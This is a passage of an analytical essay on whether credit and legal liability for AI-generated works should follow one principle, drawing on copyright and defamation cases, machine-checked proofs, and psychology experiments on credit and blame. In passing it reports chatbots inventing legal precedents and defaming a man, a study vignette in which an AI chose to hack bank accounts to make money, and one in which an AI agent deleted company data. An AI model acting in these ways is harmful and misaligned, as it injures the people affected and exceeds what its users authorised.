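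The same problem shows how named authors can handle a mistake. In January 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer was yes. Within days somebody found a gap that Gallardo and Cowen could not close. They withdrew the paper themselves and promised to make no new announcement until other specialists had reviewed it. In 2016 they published the part that survived, without claiming to have solved the problem. Claude might find such an error and could draft a correction, but it could not make Anthropic publish the correction, and it could not lose the trust of colleagues by staying silent.

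### What a machine-checked proof changes

Readers had to rely on Gallardo and Cowen and other specialists to learn whether the argument held. They can rely on Claude's proof without trusting Claude or Anthropic, because it comes with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild in which three separate proof checkers accepted the result. When anyone with the right software can test the logic, an author's promise to answer for it matters much less.

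A proof checker does not test whether the formal statement is the one people care about. According to Anthropic's own files, no machine compares the Lean statement with the paper's. The files list the differences, such as a factor of two in one estimate. Go Check Yourself separately compared the statement with the original problem and found that they matched. If somebody found a misleading sentence in the five pages, the Lean proof would stay valid, but a person at Anthropic would have to correct the text.

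It also does not check whether the paper is clearly explained or credits the right people. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had a Lean certificate before any human seemed to understand it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found the proof's citations "often irrelevant and confusing". Only an editor or a responsible author could correct those citations, which affected the people whose earlier work the proof used or ignored.

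Most of science has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. A program can recompute the statistics in a drug trial report, but it cannot confirm from the report that the patients existed or that the researchers recorded every side effect. If an AI system drafted that report, readers would have to trust that the people who signed it had checked the records.

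## Whether authorship and responsibility should follow the same principle

Scientists who sign a paper take credit for it and promise to answer for it. In most disputes over machine-made works and AI output, credit and responsibility went to different parties, or one of them went to nobody. In this table, "credited" means named or recognised as the author, and "answered" means that a court or tribunal held the party liable or that the party had accepted responsibility for errors.

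| Case | Who controlled the content | Who put it out | Who profited | Who was credited | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait of Oscar Wilde | Sarony, according to the courts | Sarony; Burrow-Giles printed the disputed copies | Both | Sarony | Burrow-Giles, for copying |
| Piano rolls of two songs | Geibel, the composer; an arranger laid out the holes | Apollo | Apollo | Geibel, for the songs | Nobody |
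| Frames of the game Pocket Money | Jones, the designer | Nova | Nova | Jones | Nobody; the rivals had copied nothing protected |
| *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* | Thaler's system, after he set it up | Thaler | Nobody | Nobody | No harm alleged |
| *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* | Disputed | Allen | Allen, who won a prize | Allen at the fair, but not on the copyright register | No harm alleged |
| *Li v. Liu* | Li, according to the court | Li, then Liu without permission | Liu, who got a free illustration | Li | Liu |
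| Nine German songs | The songwriters; OpenAI for the copies | OpenAI | OpenAI | The songwriters | OpenAI (not final) |
| Ultraman in Guangzhou | Ultraman's creators; the platform for the copies | The platform | The platform | Ultraman's owner | The platform |
| Google's overviews of two publishers | Google, through its system | Google | Google | Nobody | Google (preliminary order) |
| ChatGPT's accusation against Mark Walters | No person chose the words | OpenAI, to one journalist | OpenAI | Nobody | Nobody |
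| Character.AI conversations in *Garcia* | The company's model, with text from users | Character Technologies | Character Technologies | Nobody | The defendants settled |
| Grok's sexual images | Users chose the subject; xAI's system made the picture | Users and the Grok account | xAI | Nobody | Users under criminal law; suits against xAI are pending |
| Invented precedents in *Mata* | ChatGPT composed them | Two lawyers | The lawyers, who saved research time | LoDuca, who signed | Both lawyers and their firm |
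| Air Canada's chatbot | The chatbot composed the answer | Air Canada | Air Canada | Nobody | Air Canada |
| Spanning tree paper | OpenAI's model for the main ideas; three researchers for the final text | The researchers | The researchers, in reputation | The researchers, who disclosed the model's part | The researchers, if readers find an error |
| Invariant subspace paper | Claude, with help on the wording | Anthropic | Anthropic, in reputation | "Claude, Anthropic" | Anthropic, if readers find an error |

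The last two columns largely match for *Mata* and the two mathematical papers. In all three, somebody put a name to a text for readers who would rely on it. The columns differ in the other cases. Sarony, Li and the German songwriters received the credit, and somebody else was held responsible for copying their work. Google and Air Canada were held responsible for texts that had no recognised author. In Walters's case, the text had no recognised author and nobody had to pay him.

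The copyright disputes are weak evidence against a single principle for authorship and responsibility. An author who sues a copier is the injured party, so the author and the liable party were bound to be different. If Sarony had printed a libel under Wilde's portrait, he would probably have been both the author and the defendant. The Google and Air Canada cases are better evidence, because the text itself caused the harm and the judges assigned liability without looking for an author.

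### Control, benefit and blame

The simplest argument for one principle is that credit and blame both depend on control. A shop owner who paints a fox by hand chooses how it looks and owns the copyright in the picture. If the owner also paints a sign in the fox's paw that calls Daniel Hale a fraud, the owner chose those words too. It would be odd to let the owner claim the whole picture in a copyright suit and then disown the sign in a defamation suit. Judges and officials have also asked who supplied the expression when deciding both liability, in the Munich ruling on song lyrics, and authorship, in the refusal to register Jason Allen's picture.

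*AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship* (Moruzzi, 2026) develops this idea into a fuller theory. One example is *Red Wall*, for which the artist Andy Goldsworthy spread wet clay on a gallery wall and let it crack as it dried. A dry lakebed can crack in much the same way, but Goldsworthy chose the clay, the water and the room and can explain why, so visitors can praise him for the work or complain to him if it damages the site. Moruzzi concludes that copyright law already treats an author as a person who acts intentionally, guides the form of the work and can answer for what it expresses. On this view, the rule that authors must be human is a rough stand-in for those capacities, and a future AI system that had them could qualify as an author.

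Moruzzi's account explains well why nobody wants to call today's systems authors, but it is less successful at tying liability to authorship. Moruzzi's main example of an author's legal duty is the duty not to plagiarise, for which Moruzzi cites the chapter of American law on copyright infringement. That chapter binds everyone who copies, including people who have never authored anything. Moruzzi also accepts that when an AI system defames somebody, people turn to its developers, its users or the institutions that failed to supervise it. So being able to answer for a work may be a condition of authorship, as it is for medical journals, but many people must answer for works they did not author.

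Another argument is that whoever benefits from an AI system should bear the losses it causes. An airline that saves on wages by using a chatbot should not leave its customers to pay for the chatbot's mistakes. This is persuasive about liability, but the party that benefits is often not a plausible author. Air Canada profited from its chatbot but did not write the answer that misled Jake Moffatt.

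OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer contracts already pair benefit with burden by giving the user whatever rights exist in the output and making the user responsible for it. If the user wrote only a one-line prompt, those rights may be worth nothing, but the user is still responsible for the output and the company keeps any subscription fee. The fairness of pairing benefit with burden therefore depends on how much the benefit is worth.

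### Foucault and the punishment of authors

In a 1969 lecture, "What Is an Author?", the French philosopher Michel Foucault linked authorship and responsibility historically. He argued that texts acquired real authors "only when the author became subject to punishment" (quoted by Moruzzi). The system of ownership came later, and he dated it to the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. If he was right, authors were held responsible for texts before they owned them, and it would be strange to grant an author's rights to someone who cannot be blamed.

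Historians of the book have found some support for a link between authorship and responsibility. In *The Order of Books* (1994), Roger Chartier points out that sixteenth-century Catholic authorities organised their lists of banned books by author. In January 1642 the English House of Commons ordered printers not to print anything without the name and consent of the author. A printer who disobeyed would be treated as both printer and author. The order helped Parliament find the people behind troublesome pamphlets, but it also gave writers a say over publication.

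The history is less tidy than Foucault's account. Venice gave the historian Marcantonio Sabellico control over the printing of his history of the city in 1486, decades before the Roman lists of banned authors. Britain's Statute of Anne gave authors a time-limited exclusive right in 1710, well before the date Foucault gave for literary property. In *Authors and Owners* (1993), Mark Rose connects the growth of that right in England to the London booksellers, who wanted a secure title they could buy from writers. Punishing writers would not have served that commercial aim.

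Punishment therefore helps explain why governments wanted names on books, but explains much less about who received exclusive rights. The 1642 order also shows that Parliament could punish someone without a named author. If the writer's name was missing, the printer was held responsible instead, much as Google was for its overviews.

### Why the two might differ

The case for separate principles starts from the different purposes of copyright and liability. Copyright gives people a reason to create and publish or, in a more European view, protects the personality they put into their work. Liability compensates people who suffer harm and gives others a reason to take care. Hale loses the same customers whether the accusation against him is original or copied from elsewhere. Defamation law has long reflected this by holding people liable for repeating a libel that someone else wrote.

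Authorship and responsibility also divide differently among several people. Illustrators who jointly author a drawing of a fox share one copyright, so each additional author reduces the others' shares. A wrongdoer's liability need not shrink when there are more wrongdoers. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that under joint and several liability, a victim may collect all the damages from any one of several wrongdoers. For example, a victim who is 1% at fault and loses $100,000 can collect $99,000 from a rich defendant who is also 1% at fault, even if another defendant with much less money is 98% at fault.

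Some American states make a defendant liable for the full damages only if it bears at least half the fault, and others make each defendant pay only its own share. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides liability between developers and deployers in discrimination cases according to their relative fault. Even under that law, a court can find both the developer and the deployer at fault, whereas recognising one party as the sole author rules out all the others.

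The last difference is what happens when no one qualifies as the author or the liable party. If the fox has no author, the shop and its rival can both still use it, but if no one is liable for the accusation, Hale bears the whole loss.

### Works that nobody authored

In *Authors and Machines*, Ginsburg and Budiardjo (2019) explain how a work can have no author. They divide authorship into conception, which requires a detailed creative plan and not just a general idea, and execution, which turns that plan into a concrete work. The author may delegate execution, so the metalworkers who built Alexander Calder's huge sculptures from his models did not become their authors.

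Their best illustration comes from Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, in which the boy orders a stranded pilot to draw him a sheep. The boy is not the author of the drawing. If he had described the length and curl of the wool, the roundness of the body and the openness of the eyes, he might have shared authorship with the pilot. He could have been the sole author only if the pilot had made no expressive choices, which is unlikely when drawing by hand.

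The same test applies to machines. An ordinary tool leaves the creative choices to its user, while a machine that produces finished works at the push of a button reflects its designer's choices. Most generative AI systems fall in between, because their output depends on both the designer and the user. Sometimes neither is the author, because the user has asked for too little and the designer is too remote from the particular work. Moruzzi reports that Ginsburg and Budiardjo would leave such works free for anyone to use unless strong evidence showed that a special new right was needed as an incentive.

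In their article, they described even the most advanced machines as "little more than faithful agents" of the people who design or use them, and thought that computers could not form creative plans. That view is now hard to reconcile with the spanning tree algorithm, whose main ideas came from OpenAI's model. Their conclusion about people holds up better and may even be stronger now, because a user or designer can claim less of the plan when a model supplies more of it.

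### The responsibility gap and its critics

The corresponding worry about liability is much older than ChatGPT. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that the maker or operator of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do, so it would be wrong to hold them morally responsible or liable for its behaviour. Society could stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a gap in which nobody is responsible under traditional ideas of responsibility.

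The argument is right that no one at OpenAI could have predicted that ChatGPT would accuse Walters of embezzlement on a particular afternoon, but people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing each instance. Someone who keeps a tiger cannot know whom it will bite or when, yet courts have long held keepers of dangerous wild animals strictly liable. A company that knows its chatbot generates false accusations can likewise foresee the kind of harm. Whether it should also be strictly liable depends on how serious the danger is and how useful the chatbot is.

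Other critics doubt that the gap matters as much as Matthias thought. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), asks those who believe in such gaps to say more precisely when they arise and why they are a problem. John Danaher, in *Tragic choices and the virtue of techno-responsibility gaps* (2022), argues that some gaps are welcome because they relieve people of blame for choices in which every option is terrible. That argument may apply to a hospital with too few beds, but it offers little to Hale, since nobody faced a tragic choice about whether to call him a fraud.

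Legislators and judges can also require compensation for harm even when there is nobody to blame. The Hamm court ordered a beauty clinic to stop its chatbot's false claims without finding anybody at fault, and the European Union's new product rules will make manufacturers pay for some injuries without a finding of fault. A rule that requires a guilty state of mind is harder to satisfy, as Walters found.

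The gap also arises when people cause the harm. In a fault-based system, a pedestrian injured by a careful driver may recover nothing. The need for redress is a reason to look beyond the author for a defendant, and sometimes to set up insurance or a compensation fund, but it does not prove that anyone did wrong.

### Experiments on credit and blame

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people treat credit and blame alike. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) was inspired by *Edmond de Belamy*, an AI-generated portrait that Christie's sold for $432,500 in 2018. All the money went to the art collective Obvious, which had apparently adapted code published by Robbie Barrat, a young programmer who received none of it.

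They gave 320 American online workers a story about an artwork and the people behind it: an artist, a curator, a technologist who made the software, and the crowd whose photographs went into it. Some read that the software was a tool that carried out the artist's simple commands. Others read about an AI artist that made its own decisions. The artwork either sold for $400,000 or led to a $400,000 fine for copyright infringement, and participants divided the money or the fine among the humans.

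When the story presented the software as an agent, participants assigned less money to the artist and more to the technologist. The published test statistics imply differences of about 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium-sized. Epstein and colleagues found no sign that the description affected prizes and fines differently. That supports a single principle, at least as a description of how people think, though a sample of this size could miss a modest difference. The two stories also differed in more than their wording. The artist planned the picture in the tool version, so participants may have been responding to how much the artist had done.

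In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), the philosophers and ethicists Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued that people deserve credit for a good result only if it took some effort, talent or sacrifice, but deserve blame for a bad one if they caused it through mere carelessness. A user of a language model may therefore deserve blame for a harmful text even if they have done too little to earn praise for a useful one. They warned of "achievement gaps", in which workers produce good results that they can't claim as their own.

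Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Each participant read about Robin, who produced a blog post, skimmed it and published it. Robin had used a standard language model, a model fine-tuned on Robin's own earlier writing, or no AI. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100. The next table gives the effect of using a standard model compared with using no AI, with Cohen's *d*, the difference in standard deviations, in brackets.

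| Country | Participants | Credit for a useful post | Blame for a harmful post |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 463 | 24.7 points lower (0.96) | 5.5 points higher (0.33), not significant |
| United Kingdom | 448 | 18.5 points lower (0.74) | 11.4 points higher (0.67) |
| China | 603 | 11.8 points lower (0.59) | 3.1 points lower (0.20), not significant |

The 288 participants in Singapore are missing from this comparison because a programming error spoiled the group without AI.

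Robin received much less credit for work done with AI, but not significantly less blame. In Britain, using AI increased the blame, which the researchers had not expected. Using a model trained on Robin's own writing restored most of the credit in the United States and Singapore (17.6 points in each, *d* = 0.68) and in Britain (14.3 points, *d* = 0.58), but only a non-significant 5.1 points in China. It made little difference to blame. *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* found a similar effect for pictures in two studies with 774 British participants, who also gave the artist stronger authorship and commercial rights when the system was personalised.

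Earp and colleagues also found more blame than credit overall, but they caution that participants rated the two on different scales. The asymmetry may also reflect the study's design. In every version of the story, Robin produced a post and published it after a quick skim. The AI took over much of the writing but none of the publishing. Participants who gave credit for the writing and blame for the careless publication would produce these results without holding a double standard. One American participant said, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." A useful follow-up experiment would have Robin check every fact and still miss an error.

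In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied what a user asked an AI system to do. In one version, the user told it to make money by hacking bank accounts, and it did. In another, the user asked only for money, and the system chose the hacking. Between 52 and 56 people judged each version. When the user had specified the hacking, participants gave the user 86.7 points of blame out of 100 and the AI 47.4 (*d* = 0.96). When the user had set only the goal, the user's blame fell to 49.7 and the AI's rose to 73.7 (*d* = 0.48). People thus distinguish between a user who wants a result and one who chooses the harmful means, though they still give a fair amount of blame to a user who only set the goal.

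Much of the blame in that experiment went to a system that cannot pay anyone. Nguyen and colleagues studied how people reassign such blame when they have to give it to someone else. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four stories, which included a voice-cloning scam and an AI agent that deleted a company's data. Of the 190 participants in this analysis, 36% gave the AI system some of the fault. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

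One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. In the second round, without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the deployer's fell to 30%. Where a victim's fault reduces the compensation, the extra 15 points would cost a victim with a $100,000 loss another $15,000. In 73% of the divisions that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or the user instead of going entirely to the deployer. Part of this is arithmetic, because the remaining shares must still total 100% when one party drops out. On a stricter measure that allows for this, the figure was 27%.

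Nguyen and colleagues do not insist that the deployer take on all of the AI's share of the blame, so this blame was not necessarily misplaced. But when people hold the machine responsible, the blame can end up falling on the person the machine injured. California bars defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, but this does not prevent that outcome, because jurors can still shift fault to the victim.

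### What intuitions can settle

These results help predict how jurors and the public will react. Calling an AI system an agent can move blame away from the person who used it, which would matter to a lawyer for an AI company. A legislator who wants people to disclose their use of AI should know that disclosure may reduce the credit they get without reducing their blame.

People's judgments about credit are a poor guide to who should own a copyright. Some participants said they gave Robin little credit because Robin had made little effort, but American copyright law does not reward effort. Porsdam Mann and colleagues write that users' claims to intellectual property depend on "labour or creativity". That is a reasonable view of moral credit, but it overstates the role of labour in American law.

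People also judge differently when the result is their own. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who could freely use ChatGPT tended to take credit for correct answers and blame the AI for errors. Observers judged Robin in the opposite way. If users and observers disagree this predictably, neither group's intuitions can be the standard for judging the other's.

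*What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) warns that users of AI risk "losing on both sides", since they bear all the responsibility but share the credit with the system. This sounds unfair if the credit and the blame are for the same act. But if a user left the writing to the system and published the result without checking it, it seems fair to share the credit for the writing and to blame the user alone for publishing it. The complaint is stronger when a user did careful creative work and loses credit because observers assume the machine did everything.

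*Not All Authors Are Equal* (Brake, Lee and Friedman, 2026) reports five experiments with 1,705 participants about a poet who enters a contest with a poem they didn't write. In the first three, participants condemned taking the poem from a little-known blog more than taking it from a friend or from ChatGPT, and saw little difference between the friend and ChatGPT. A contest judge has reason to object in all three cases because the poet did not write the poem, but the blogger has an additional complaint. Naming the right author and compensating the injured person are different remedies, so a poet who copied from ChatGPT might have to correct the credit without owing anyone compensation.

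### One advertisement in four versions

Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop makes the advertisement in four ways, and each version contains the false claim that Hale was convicted of fraud.

The owner first types a bare request for a fox mending a bicycle and a few lines about bad mechanics. Like the boy who ordered a sheep, the owner is not the author of what comes back. If liability also depended on control over the words, the owner would not be liable for the accusation, and Matthias's argument would excuse the provider as well. Hale could sue nobody, although the owner had the sentence on the screen and published it. A defender of the single principle can correctly reply that the owner controlled the publication, which rescues Hale's claim. But control over publication gives the owner no copyright in the fox, so a court still has to ask separately who shaped the expression and who released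 it, and applying the single principle then leads to the same results as applying two.

In the second version, the owner writes 300 words describing the fox's lowered head, the paw on the wheel and the lamp in the upper right corner, and the tool follows the description. Lawyers disagree about what rights this gives the owner. Ginsburg and Budiardjo's reasoning could support a copyright claim to the features the owner planned in detail. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) argues that a series of sophisticated prompts might at most have a thin copyright of its own, which would not cover the picture. A court in Beijing might protect the picture if the owner had kept good records.

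The 300-word prompt doesn't mention Hale. The owner has far more control over the fox than before but no more over the accusation, so an overall score for the user's control would be wrong about one or the other. If the prompt had included six or seven words demanding a line about Hale's fraud, the owner would be much more to blame and the provider would have a better defence, however long the rest of the prompt was. Carro and Lagnado's participants likewise thought the user who ordered the hacking was much more to blame.

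Heavy editing comes closest to making one person both the author and the responsible party. The owner repaints the fox's face, rewrites three of the four lines and corrects the grammar of the fourth, which accuses Hale. The owner now has a copyright in the new painting and writing. The correction also proves that the owner read the accusation, which makes it harder for the owner to deny being careless. Both views give this owner credit and blame, but the evidence for credit is the repainting and rewriting, while the evidence for blame is the grammar correction.

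In the last version, the owner connects the tool to the shop's website and lets it post advertisements that no one at the shop reads. This does not make the owner an author, since the U.S. Copyright Office does not accept that people become authors by adopting an output. If only people who knew and chose the words were responsible, this owner would be excused, and every business would have a reason to stop reading what its tools post. American defamation law has a version of that problem when the victim is a public figure, although courts can treat deliberately avoiding the truth as evidence of recklessness. Hale, a private person, would usually have to show only that a careful shop would have read its own advertisements.

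The owner may sincerely feel that the advertisement was not the shop's work. *Owning what one did not make*, a paper on the psychology of working with AI, predicts that people who had little influence over a text will feel less responsible for it, but adds that this does not excuse a publisher from checking it. An owner who hired a copywriter and printed the leaflet unread would feel much the same way, and Hale could sue the shop in that case too.
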